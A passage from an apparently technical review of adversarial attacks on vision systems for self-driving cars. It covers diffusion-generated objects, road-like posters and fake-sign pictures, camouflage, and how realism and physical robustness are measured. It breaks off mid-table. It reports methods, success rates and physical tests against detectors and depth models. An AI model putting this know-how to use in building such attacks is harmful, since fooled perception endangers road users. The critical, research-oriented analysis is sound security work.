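The sign in the paper's equations is also a problem. In the Gaussian case J is negative, so subtracting w · Jδ moves the latent in the direction that raises the loss, which would tend to make the target seem nearer. The pseudocode instead shifts the latent by +δ, which would lower the loss, but then refers back to the equations. The measured shifts went in the intended direction, so the code probably uses the sign that lowers the loss.

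### Results on 459 street scenes

Chen and colleagues built their test set from KITTI, a collection of driving footage. They selected 459 scenes on straight roads and at roadsides, and used a segmentation tool to mark targets such as cyclists, pedestrians and parked cars. They tested four convolutional depth models and one transformer-based model, DepthAnything. They saved the images as JPEGs before testing, so the attack had to survive ordinary compression.

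The baseline was AdvRM, an earlier attack that puts one optimised patch on the road. The table gives the average increase in the target's estimated distance.

| Depth model | AdvRM, one patch | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | 31% | 17% | 32% | 59% |
| DepthHints | 21% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| ManyDepth | 12% | 14% | 25% | 43% |
| MonoDEVSNet | 22% | 14% | 28% | 52% |
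| DepthAnything | 4% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| Average | 18% | 14% | 26% | 46% |

The paper's headline comparison, 46% against 18%, is between four objects and one patch. A single object beat the patch on only two of the five models. Chen and colleagues write that their method does better on every model, but this is true only with two or more objects. They regard being able to place objects in several spots as a basic advantage of their method, since AdvRM is limited to one fixed patch. That is a fair point about the two methods as they stand, but it doesn't show that an object is more effective than a patch of the same size. A comparison with several patches in equally well-chosen places would have been better.

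The result for DepthAnything is more persuasive. It was the hardest model to fool, and AdvRM barely affected it, but a single generated object had three times AdvRM's effect.

Chen and colleagues also compared JVPG with three other ways of guiding a diffusion model, using the same places and descriptions. The average shift was 46% for JVPG, 40% for ADMM-Diff, 29% for DPS and 19% for MPGD. JVPG's lead over ADMM-Diff comes from three models. The two methods tied at 52% on MonoDEVSNet, and JVPG led by one percentage point on ManyDepth. JVPG also had the best CLIP score, about 22.2 against 21.4 to 21.6 for the others, though CLIP scores don't measure how well an object fits the scene. In the paper's examples, DPS and ADMM-Diff left noisy patterns and distorted shapes, while MPGD's objects were smooth but seemed disconnected from their surroundings.

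JVPG seems to work better than these alternatives. The ablation does not show why, because it removes guidance altogether instead of only the Jacobian. Without guidance, inserting up to four ordinary objects changed MonoDepth2's estimates by between 0% and −4%. An unusual object in a sensitive place is evidently not enough to fool the model, and almost all of the effect comes from optimising how the object looks.

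Chen and colleagues ran a physical test at a closed site, placing printed objects near a cyclist, a pedestrian and a vehicle. The effect was always weaker than in the digital version. They suggest that the depth estimate for the pedestrian shifted most because pedestrians are less prominent and give a depth model fewer geometric cues. However, the pedestrian was paired with a cone and the vehicle with leaves, so the difference could also come from the objects.

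### Other ways to fit a scene

Other attacks control fewer parts of the fit, or control them differently. Zhao, Liang and colleagues (*ObjectAdv*) alter an object already in a photograph, and Fang and colleagues do the same with vehicles. Xing and colleagues insert a flat picture, and *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* describes a poster lying on the road. The table shows what determines each part of the fit.

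| Attack | Kind of object | Place | Size and perspective | Colour and light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Vision-language model | Depth model's sensitivity | Target's distance, then inpainting | Inpainting |
| Xing and colleagues | Language model's prompt | Language model | Language model chooses the scale | No adjustment to the scene |
| *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* | Always a piece of road | Road near the car | 3D geometry | Photographs of roads |
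| Zhao and colleagues | Original photograph | Original photograph | Original photograph | Diffusion model, with smoothed edges |
| Fang and colleagues | Original photograph | Original photograph | Original photograph | Surroundings, or something typical of the scene |

### Language models that choose the picture and its place

Before building their own attack, MAGIC, Xing and colleagues measured how much a scene affects the prompt-only stop signs that Sato and colleagues had released. YOLOv5 detected a stop sign in 37% of the pictures on a black background, but in only 12% to 17% when they were placed in three street scenes. Position had little effect on the results for large pictures but a strong effect for small ones. Some of the positions that worked were absurd, such as the middle of the sky.

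MAGIC divides the work among three agents, each a multimodal language model with its own instructions. The first writes a prompt for Stable Diffusion 2, meant to produce a picture that a detector will classify as a stop sign but that looks like abstract art to a person. The second receives the street scene with its parts numbered and chooses the picture's position and size. The third runs the target detector on the result. A separate language model, standing in for a human observer, rates how natural the position and size look on a scale from 0 to 1. If the detector's confidence or the naturalness score is too low, the third agent suggests changes and the process starts again.

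Xing and colleagues tested MAGIC in the six street scenes they had used to retest the prompt-only signs, with 50 pictures per scene. Averaged over the same three detectors, 79% to 91% of the pictures made the detectors report a false stop sign. Good placement alone added only a few percentage points. When MAGIC's second agent placed the prompt-only signs with altered text or pattern, their average success rose from about 44% to about 48%.

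Most of the improvement depends on feedback from the detector, as a test in two of the scenes shows:

| Version of the attack | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent only | 3% | 1% |
| With chosen placement | 5% | 5% |
| With feedback on the detector's response | 45% | 50% |
| Full method | 81% | 84% |

This makes MAGIC a black-box search that queries the target, so its success rate is not directly comparable with that of pictures made without feedback. The jump in the last row is harder to interpret because the full method adds both the placement agent and the naturalness check to the detector feedback, and the table doesn't separate their effects. One possible explanation is that detectors tend to report signs in places where signs make sense.

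The naturalness score covers only position and size, so it doesn't measure whether a person would see a stop sign in the picture. In a small physical test at a bus stop and on a road beside a college, the printed pictures also fooled YOLOv10, although the detectors' confidence was generally lower than in the digital tests.

### A poster that looks like the road

AdvRoad, the attack in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, uses posters that look like the road itself to make a 3D detector report a vehicle where there is none. The researchers photographed roads with a drone and cropped out more than 2,000 pieces about the size of a vehicle. They used these to train a GAN to make posters that the discriminator would classify as real road surface and the detector would classify as a vehicle. Then, for each scene, they froze the generator and adjusted its input numbers to find a poster that worked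 especially well in that scene. They limited how far those numbers could move, which kept the poster realistic.

The software projects the 2 m by 4 m posters onto the image from their positions on the road, so their size and perspective are right for the camera. In the digital test, the researchers placed posters 7 to 10 m from the car in 1,000 nuScenes frames, at two positions per frame. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported an object centred less than 2 m from the poster's centre. The confidence threshold was only 0.1, so a detector with a higher threshold would probably report fewer of these vehicles.

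Success rates ranged from 37% to 63% across six detectors, and from 8% to 29% with a stricter distance limit of 0.5 m. On one version of the detector BEVDet, the method's two steps together succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 23% for the trained generator alone and 27% for searching the inputs of an ordinary road GAN.

An ordinary photograph of a vehicle, printed on a poster the same size as AdvRoad's, fooled one detector 45% of the time, compared with 49% for AdvRoad. AdvRoad had a much larger lead on the other detectors. A driver would easily notice the photograph. AdvRoad's posters changed the image less, with an LPIPS difference of 0.15 on BEVDet compared with 0.21 for the photograph, but this is only indirect evidence about what a driver would notice.

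Making the posters look like road clearly weakens the attack. AdvRoad's posters succeeded 63% of the time on BEVDet and 45% on BEVFormer, while an earlier poster, optimised without regard to appearance, succeeded 91% and 83% of the time. But the earlier method produces a single conspicuous poster, and that poster's success rate fell below 2% after the detector had two rounds of extra training on it. AdvRoad can produce many different posters, and they still succeeded about 20% of the time after similar training. A version printed on cheap banner fabric fooled a custom-trained detector in 170 of 344 attempts in sunlight and 78 of 276 in shade.

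### Changing only the object in the photograph

If the object is already in the scene, the main difficulty is changing it without damaging its surroundings. Zhao and colleagues protect the surroundings by using the diffusion model's attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word of the prompt. For a photograph of a monarch butterfly, they mark the areas that respond strongly to "monarch" or "butterfly" and restore the original latent everywhere else.

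The attack acts only in the last five of 50 denoising steps. It replaces the true category in the prompt with a related one, such as "cockatoo" for a lorikeet, and uses a classifier's gradient to push the image towards being misclassified. The edited object may not blend with the untouched background, so a term in the loss penalises mismatches in a band around the object's edge. This term uses a Fourier transform to separate gradual changes from sharp ones, then compares the original and edited images to find where their smooth parts differ.

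On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled each of three white-box classifiers at least 99% of the time. With ResNet-50 as the target, using a mask to limit the changes to the object lowered success only from 99.5% to 99.2% and improved the FID from 39.6 to 26.8. With the mask but no edge smoothing, the FID was 30.5. Replacing the object mask with a random one lowered success to 84.6%.

Images optimised on ResNet-50 transferred less well, fooling five other classifiers 45% of the time on average, compared with 62% for DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion-based method that can alter the whole picture. Zhao and colleagues argue that such methods transfer well mainly because they distort the image. Their own method did better when they counted only successes that passed a quality threshold. The argument is plausible, but one of their two thresholds is based on how closely the pixels match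 the original photograph, which strongly favours an attack that leaves the background alone.

Switching the prompt could change the correct label, as could the guidance that made a van more like an ambulance. Automatic quality scores can't rule this out, because a good picture of a cockatoo would also score well.

### Taking colours from the surroundings

Camouflage has to match a vehicle to its scene while keeping it recognisable as a vehicle. In an earlier approach, *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) described the surroundings in words. They generated clothing patches from prompts such as one for leaf-like green colours. Each patch gradually drifted away from its prompt as they optimised it against a detector, so they added two penalties to stop this, one for changes in how the picture responds to the prompt and one for changes in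 the final latent.

Fang and colleagues use an image of the surroundings as the reference, instead of a description. Their image-level version uses a ring of pixels around the vehicle. This suits a single photograph, but a moving vehicle would need repainting in each new place. Their scene-level version therefore sorts photographs into types, such as urban, rural and lake, and picks something common in each type as the reference. For example, it uses water for boats on a lake and trees for cars in a car park.

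The image generator trains in two stages. In the first, it learns to copy the reference style while preserving the vehicle's lightness pattern, which carries most of its visible structure. The second stage adds an attack loss, which falls when the detector classifies the vehicle as background, and a penalty that keeps the colours close to those from the first stage. When the two stages were combined into one, the generator at first often failed to draw a vehicle. The detector then correctly reported none, which also lowered the attack loss.

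The tests used 400 photographs from COCO and 728 aerial images from New Zealand. The method outperformed the best earlier attack of this type by more than 38%. Its edits lowered detectors' average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by at least 69 percentage points compared with unedited photographs. On COCO, for example, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 85.6% to 15.0% with the image-level version and 16.6% with the scene-level version. The edits also lowered the scores of detectors they were not optimised against by at least 47 points.

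Part of that drop comes from the object blending into its scene. When Fang and colleagues applied the style without attacking the detector, Faster R-CNN's score on COCO still fell to 67.2% and 65.1%. The effect was stronger in one of the aerial tests, where the scene-level style alone reduced the score of another detector, ViTDet, from 97.8% to 52.9%. A detector that misses a car painted to match its surroundings may be making a mistake that a person could make too.

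In the human study, participants saw the results of three methods and chose the one whose style best matched the reference area. They preferred the new method in 53% of image-level cases and 85% of scene-level cases. These results are evidence that the colours and textures match, which is one part of scene consistency. The study doesn't show whether people would notice the camouflage or could still find the vehicle.

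Fang and colleagues also describe where the matching fails. In a photograph taken from the ground, the ring around a car can include things far behind it, so the car may take on a mixture of road, buildings and sky. A single photograph also doesn't separate a vehicle's paint from the light falling on it, so the edited image doesn't specify a paint scheme that would look the same from another angle or at another time of day.

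## How are realism and scene consistency measured?

Papers on adversarial objects describe their results as "realistic", "natural" or "stealthy", often without separating four properties. Realism is whether the object, looked at by itself, resembles a photograph of a real thing. Description match is whether the object fits its description. Scene consistency is whether it belongs in the scene, with the right place, size, perspective, lighting and shadow. Stealth is whether people fail to notice anything wrong.

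An object can look realistic and match its text description without fitting the scene. For example, a generator might draw a sharp, correctly coloured traffic cone that hangs half a metre above the road and casts no shadow. A driver glancing past might miss these errors, though someone waiting at the kerb would probably notice them.

Many papers don't test realism or scene consistency at all. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty claimed their attacks were natural or stealthy, but 11 of those reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five had asked people to judge it.

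### What the automatic measures compute

The simplest measures are norms, which summarize how much the pixels changed. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes three norms as approximations of the difference a person perceives. They suit faint patterns, but an inserted object replaces every pixel it covers, so the norm is large no matter how realistic the object looks.

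Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time. For matching windows a and b,

SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σ_ab is the covariance, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the ratio stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1, and the final score is the average over all windows. LPIPS also compares two images, but uses neural-network features weighted to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

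Both measures need a reference image, and the choice of reference determines what they measure. If the reference is the original empty road, they measure how much the attacker changed. Suppose the cone covers 1% of the picture and the windows there score 0.3 on average. The SSIM is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993, and it would be about the same if the cone stood on the road. Adding the missing shadow would lower the score, to 0.991 if the shadow covers another 1% of the picture with a local score of 0.8.

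*Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) tested image editors by asking them to switch a lamp on or off in a photograph. On the usual measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, a model that left the photograph unchanged sometimes scored best.

A photograph of the same road with a real cone on it would be a better reference. The floating cone would then lose points, but so would a cone standing properly on the road a metre to the left. Even with a good reference, the scores can be hard to interpret. *LuxDiT* (2025) compared four ways of lighting an inserted object, using a rendering with the correct light as the reference. The SSIM scores ranged only from 0.986 to 0.990. People preferred the top-scoring method to each of the others in 55% to 61% of images. The SSIM ranking was consistent with these preferences, but readers can't tell from a gap of 0.004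 how visible the difference was.

For Fréchet inception distance (FID), a classification network turns every image into a list of features, and the measure compares the features' averages and spread across the real and generated sets. With only one feature, the formula would be

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

where r stands for the real set and g for the generated one. The full version uses about 2,000 features and also compares the correlations between them. A low FID for cropped pictures of cones is evidence that the cones look real as a group. It can't grade a single cone, and if the crops leave out the road, the gap under the cone has no effect on the result. FID for whole scenes does include the gap. However, the network learned its features by naming objects, and a cone half a metre too high is still a cone, so the effect is probably small.

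The CLIP score is the usual measure of how well an image matches a text description. It is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's representations of the image and the text, often multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues chose it over FID because an object generated from free text has no fixed set of real images to match. It was their only measure of realism, and they did not ask people to judge the images. All the guidance methods they compared scored about 21 to 22. The floating cone would also score well, because it clearly matches the description of a traffic cone.

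Describing a scene's flaw in words doesn't seem to help CLIP find it. For *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) rendered 500 simple scenes, each in one correct version and ten flawed ones, with flaws such as floating objects, missing shadows and wrong reflections. On the standard test images, CLIP had to pick the best of eleven descriptions for each image and was right 6.2% of the time, less than the 9.1% it would have got by always giving the same answer. It labelled 90% of the flawed images as correct, but only 45% of the correct ones. The majority vote of three people scored 96% at telling correct images from flawed ones, with both groups weighted equally.

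That result is a reason for caution about *LightHarmony3D* (2026), which scores inserted objects in a similar way. It uses a vision-language model to measure how closely each image matches two descriptions, one of natural lighting and consistent shadows and the other of halos and unnatural shadows. This approach is appealing because preparing correct reference images took about 12 hours of manual work per scene.

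### The AdvCam study

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, asked people whether adversarial images looked realistic. Their attack, AdvCam, disguises a large change to an image as something ordinary, such as stains or snow on a road sign. They compared it with an adversarial patch and with PGD, a classic attack, which was limited to changing each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 130 participants saw the images one at a time in random order and labelled each "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic".

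Participants chose "natural and realistic" 19.0% of the time for the patch, 77.3% for PGD and 80.7% for AdvCam. The patch clearly looked worse. AdvCam and PGD differ by only 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of about 1.5 points on each figure, which is too little to show that AdvCam looks more natural. Duan and colleagues conclude only that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD, which is fair for these digital images.

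Duan and colleagues report no result for unaltered photographs. If people had accepted 82% of those, AdvCam images would be almost indistinguishable from ordinary photographs by this test, but if people had accepted 98%, about one AdvCam image in six would have looked wrong because of the attack. They also tested only images from successful attacks, increasing AdvCam's strength step by step until each attack worked.

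Duan and colleagues call these percentages "stealthiness" scores, but they also define stealthiness as whether people can detect the change, and their formulas compute it as a distance from a reference style. Chen and colleagues add another meaning when they say that anomaly-detection software can easily filter out patches. An object could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, someone may find a picture of a stained road sign perfectly natural and still notice the stain.

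### The Physical Attack Naturalness dataset

Li and colleagues built the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset to compare attacks under the same conditions. They used a driving simulator to render 2,688 images of vehicles that were clean, painted with harmless decoration or altered by one of five published attacks. The images varied in background, brightness, distance and camera angle.

The 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze about 60 times a second. They then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 images, and at least ten people rated each image.

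In PAN, clean vehicles averaged 3.93 for naturalness and the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77, so AdvCam scored at most 2.77. People had accepted AdvCam four times out of five in 2020, but the two results don't contradict each other. PAN tested a version that put a cartoon character on a car, used a different scale, and also showed participants clean vehicles for comparison.

Changing the viewing conditions raised naturalness by up to 35%, compared with up to 8% for choosing a better picture to hide the attack in. Attacks generally looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. Viewing conditions could also change the ranking of attacks. Another attack, UPC, looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 m and at some camera angles. A study that shows every attack from one position could therefore produce a wrong conclusion even without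 deliberate bias.

People gave lower ratings when they looked at the vehicle longer or their gaze was more concentrated. Li and colleagues suggest designing attacks that draw the gaze elsewhere. But the link between gaze and ratings is only a correlation. A strange pattern could both attract attention and lower the rating, in which case moving the gaze would not make the pattern look more natural.

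They also trained a model, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), to predict the ratings. It has a learned reference vector for each of the five rating levels and compares the image's features with all five. The similarities become probabilities p₁ to p₅, and the predicted rating is their weighted average:

rating = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

Training brings these probabilities closer to the distribution of people's ratings, so the model also learns where people disagreed. Another part of the loss compares the areas the model relies on with the areas people looked at. Without it, models tended to base their predictions on irrelevant parts of the background.

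The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Li and colleagues trained the learned measures on PAN and tested them, without further training, on 504 real photographs.

| Measure | Simulated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| E-LPIPS, a more robust version of LPIPS | 0.41 | −0.38 |
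| HyperIQA, a general image-quality model | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The relationship between people's ratings and both LPIPS and E-LPIPS reversed between simulated and real images, so neither metric can safely replace human ratings. Most of the improvement on simulated images came from the PAN dataset rather than DPA's design. HyperIQA scored 0.16 before training on PAN and 0.73 afterwards, close to DPA's 0.75. Both models lost much of their accuracy on real photographs. DPA learned from attacks on vehicle surfaces, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would rate a generated cone beside a vehicle. Li and colleagues did not test FID or CLIP scores.

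### How the question, the viewing time and a warning change the result

The wording of the stop-sign study's question may have led people to reject real signs, and the phrase "natural and realistic" has a similar problem. A participant could reject an image because it is blurry, or because the object looks artificial or is out of place. "Is anything in this picture in the wrong place?" would be a better question about the floating cone, although it tells people what to look for.

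Comparisons avoid some of these problems but, as with Yan and colleagues' vote on patches, the winner may still look fake.

Viewing time should match the situation the claim is about. PAN showed each image for 2.5 seconds, a time chosen through a pilot study to let people look over the image without tiring them. A car at 50 km/h travels about 35 m in that time. A driver may look at a roadside object for much less time, while a pedestrian or a maintenance worker may look for longer. More time should make a missing shadow easier to find, but PAN can't measure this effect because it didn't vary the viewing time.

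A warning probably changes the result even more, because it changes the viewers' task. Suppose that unwarned viewers report something odd in 10% of attacked scenes and 2% of ordinary ones, and that warned viewers do so in 60% and 40%. Testing only attacked scenes would make the attack seem six times as noticeable after a warning. The gap between attacked and ordinary scenes grows much less, from 8 to 20 percentage points, because warned viewers also raise many false alarms. A study must include ordinary scenes to separate better detection from a greater tendency to report something odd.

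Participants in the AdvCam and PAN studies knew that they were judging naturalness, which mildly warned them that some images might look unnatural. Their ratings therefore don't measure how often an unprepared person would notice the attack. To measure that, researchers would have to give people another task, such as deciding whether it is safe to pull out into traffic, and ask afterwards whether they had seen anything unusual. Each participant could do this only once, because after the question they would be looking for anything unusual in later images. That makes such studies expensive, which may be why papers usually report ratings instead.

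### Vision-language models as judges

Recent work on non-adversarial image editing has developed more direct tests of scene consistency. These tests are relevant here because an inserted adversarial object, such as a cone, has to satisfy the same requirements as any other inserted object.

In *PhysInsert*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rendered complete 3D scenes with and without an object to get a reference with the correct shadows and reflections. They used image editors to insert the object and compared the results with the reference. GPT-5.5 also rated each result's physical plausibility three times. The table shows four of the seven methods they tested.

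| Method | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | GPT-5.5 rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysInsert | 0.877 | 0.112 | 42.0 | 3.52 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.823 | 0.153 | 46.6 | 3.48 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.702 | 0.295 | 53.5 | 3.17 |
| OmniPaint | 0.830 | 0.173 | 73.5 | 2.06 |

OmniPaint had the second-best SSIM of all seven methods but the worst plausibility rating, while GPT-Image-2 had the worst SSIM and the third-best rating. This is probably because OmniPaint fills in a masked area and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, while GPT-Image-2 may redraw more of it. FID ranked all seven methods in the same order as GPT-5.5 did, so it can track plausibility when the reference set shows the same scenes, though it doesn't identify which object is floating.

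A single rating doesn't identify the flaw either. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) tells its judge to consider lighting and shadow, scale and perspective, reflections, and gravity, and to answer "no" when uncertain. The same instruction also asks about beauty and colour harmony, so a "no" could mean that an orange cone floats or that its colour clashes with the scene.

*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) splits the judgement into smaller questions. For each of 900 edits, people marked the areas where physical evidence should appear, such as a shadow or a point of contact. GPT-5 wrote four or five yes/no questions about those areas, and people checked them. A vision-language model answered the questions from a crop of the edited area, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones. Marking the areas and using a stronger model to answer the questions both brought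 the results closer to people's preferences.

This method could catch the floating cone, because the question "Does the base of the cone touch the road?" has a clear answer as long as the crop includes the road underneath. But somebody has to think of the question, and a list of questions about shadows and contact would miss a cone that is twice its proper size.

How well such judges agree with people depends on what they are judging. *PhyEditBench* (2026) had people and a vision-language model rank the outputs of four image editors. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two rankings was 0.65 for following instructions, 0.56 for physical plausibility, and notably lower for image quality. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.56 means the judge and the people put 78% of pairs in the same order.

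In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), four people and several candidate judges scored 200 edited images using the same scoring instructions. For how well an image carried out the reasoning behind its editing instruction, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's. For visual plausibility, the highest correlation was only 0.41, although that judge's scores differed from people's by just 0.27 points on average, compared with 0.48 for reasoning. Most images probably received similar plausibility scores, so the judge could come close without ranking them well. Reporting only the average error would make this judge look better than it is.

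Judges do worse when a task requires exact lighting or geometry. Küchler and colleagues took about 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, one with a lamp on and one with it off, and asked image editors to switch the lamp on. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose whether the real photograph or the edited one had more realistic lighting. When the editor was Flux 2 Max, GPT-5.5 chose the real photograph only 28% of the time and Gemini 25%. A good judge would choose it 50% of the time even if the edits were perfect, yet Flux 2 Max ranked only fourth of six when Küchler and colleagues measured the light itself. GPT Image 1.5 shared last place on that measure but has the highest PICABench scores both overall and for light-source effects.

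In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) took two views of a room and replaced one object in the second view with the same object seen from a different angle. People identified the inconsistent object in 84.8% of 615 pairs. The best model, GPT-5, scored about 34%, and guessing would score 8%. More reasoning effort did not help. Models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

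Training a judge for the task helps, but the judge may learn the wrong cues. Esfahani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, to name the flaws in their rendered scenes. It averaged 64% across the eleven labels on new scenes, but 41% when the researchers produced the same kinds of flaw by a different method, such as pasting in a shadow instead of moving the light. People scored 82% on the standard scenes.

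An adversarial object built to fool one vision model may also mislead the model that grades it, as Hu and colleagues' CLIP scores suggested. The risk is greater if the attack uses the grading model during optimisation, as MAGIC does with its language model's naturalness score, because a high score then mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

### The minimum evidence for a claim of realism

Guesmi and colleagues call for standard evaluation criteria for physical attacks. For an inserted object, a study needs at least the following to support a claim that it looks real:

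- The study should name the property it measured. A CLIP score supports "matches its description" and nothing more. A claim about stealth needs people who were free to overlook the object.
- It should give the exact question, what participants knew beforehand, how long they looked, and how large the object appeared. It should also give the number of participants and explain how the researchers chose the images, including whether they left out failed attacks.
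- Participants should see unaltered photographs and ordinary generated objects in the same places. The photographs show how often people object to a normal scene. The ordinary objects show how much of the unnatural look comes from the attack and how much from the generator.
- Objects should appear at several distances and in different light, since the ranking of attacks can change with both.
- If a model does the judging, the study should name its version, give its instructions, and report its agreement with people on similar images. The attack should not have used that model during optimisation.
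- The study should report how often the same image both fools the target model and passes the human test. If 60% of images do the first and 60% do the second, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

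## Do generated objects still deceive when they are physical and seen from many angles?

In a digital test, the target model receives exactly the pixels the attacker chose. A physical object reaches the model through a printer, a lens and the camera's software, at a distance and angle the attacker may not control. The printed leaves and cone changed depth estimates less than their digital versions did, and the posters that look like road worked less well in shade than in sunlight. Later attacks still had fairly high success rates with real posters, props and 3D-printed objects. The most ambitious, a single figure meant to fool both a camera detector and a camera-LiDAR detector, exists only in simulation.

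### What printing, distance, light and the camera change

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can. Attackers therefore often add a penalty for unprintable colours. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, write it as:

L_nps = (1/|P|) · Σ min (p − c)²

The sum runs over the colours p of all |P| pixels in the patch, and the minimum runs over the colours c the printer can produce. If the brightest printable green is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a pixel's green value is 1.0, that pixel's penalty is 0.04. A second penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine detail that a print or a blurred photograph would lose.

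Distance also removes detail. With a camera whose focal length is 2,000 pixels, a 60 cm poster is 240 pixels wide at 5 m but only 40 pixels wide at 30 m. Turning it 60° away from the camera halves that width to about 20 pixels. In poor light the camera needs a longer exposure, which adds blur, or more amplification, which adds noise. Its software then adjusts the colour balance, smooths noise, sharpens edges and usually compresses the result, and each of these steps can alter a pattern that the attacker tuned pixel by pixel.

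A 3D object shows a different surface from each side, so the attack has to work on all of them, whereas a flat poster seen at an angle shows the same picture, only narrower.

### Optimising for the average view

The standard way to prepare an attack for these changes is expectation over transformation (EoT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker minimises the average loss over many random conditions instead of the loss on one image:

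min over A of E_{g∼T} [ L( f( g(A) ) ) ]

Here A is the adversarial image or texture, and g is one random set of conditions, such as a distance, an angle and a brightness. T is the distribution the attacker draws g from, f is the target model, and the loss L falls as the model gets closer to the intended error. The attacker can't try every set of conditions, so they draw a few at each step and average the losses.

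Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, used a version of this for 3D-printable objects:

min E_v [ L( I_v(M_adv), y* ) ] + β · R(M_adv, M)

The random condition is now the viewpoint v. M is the original object, M_adv is the altered one, I_v is its image from that viewpoint, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. The penalty R, with weight β, keeps the altered object close to the original in colour and shape.

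The best design on average may not be the best from any one side. Suppose an attacker wants a detector to miss an object and uses the detector's confidence as the loss. Two designs give these values:

| View | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Side | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Back | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.40 |

An attacker who optimises with front views alone would choose design A, while one who uses EoT, which optimises the average over views, would choose design B. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, B is better because the detector misses it from all three sides and misses A only from the front. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector still misses A from the front but finds B from every side. A lower average confidence therefore doesn't guarantee more misses.

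The result also depends on which conditions the attacker includes. Liang and colleagues varied rotation by up to 20° and brightness by up to 10% either way, much less variation than a street camera would record.

### DiffSign: posters that cameras read as road signs

Ma and colleagues developed DiffSign in 2025 to strengthen the prompt-only stop signs that they had found so weak in their retest. The prompt still names the sign but asks for something odd, such as a ghost painted on it, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws the picture. The attack then adjusts the starting latent and the embedding of the empty prompt until the detector YOLOv5 reports the chosen sign. Its detection loss is the average over k boxes of

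max(θ − c, 0)²

where θ is the detector's confidence threshold and c is a box's confidence for the chosen sign. A box that already exceeds the threshold adds nothing to the loss.

The attack uses only the k detection boxes that overlap the generated picture most. Without this filter, the optimisation produced many detections in the background, and success in digital tests fell from 82.2% to 19.2%. To avoid the same problem, once the detector finds a sign in the generated picture, the attack cuts out that part and continues with it alone. It pastes the cut-out into street photographs under varied transformations, which is a form of expectation over transformation (EoT).

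A second loss uses CLIP to make the picture resemble the odd part of the prompt, excluding the words for the sign. Removing this loss raised success to 88.6%, but the pictures often contained a readable "STOP". Keeping it lowers success by about six percentage points, but people are less likely to take the picture for a sign.

Stable Diffusion has learned little about Chinese speed-limit signs, and the basic attack succeeded on them only 14.6% of the time. Starting from an inverted image of a real sign and replacing part of its description raised the success rate to 82.5%. The attack's success apparently depends as much on what the generator has learned as on the optimisation.

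Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as 60 cm square posters and filmed them from several angles, at distances of up to 30 m. The camera settings matched those in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. YOLOv5, the model used for optimisation, detected the chosen sign in 83.3% of video frames overall.

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (about 18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
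| Cloudy (about 7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (about 80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the stop-sign poster's lower success rate at night to low visibility. Darkness can't be the whole explanation, because the speed-limit poster's success rate barely dropped. The two posters had different designs, and the researchers used differently trained versions of YOLOv5 to detect them. Ma and colleagues also argue that the stop-sign poster could still succeed every time at night in a commercial system, since such systems remember a sign after detecting it once. They infer this from how those systems behave, and did not try the stop-sign poster on the commercial cars they tested.

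Distance had very different effects on different detectors. This table is for the stop-sign poster on a sunny day, seen straight on:

| Distance | YOLOv5 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
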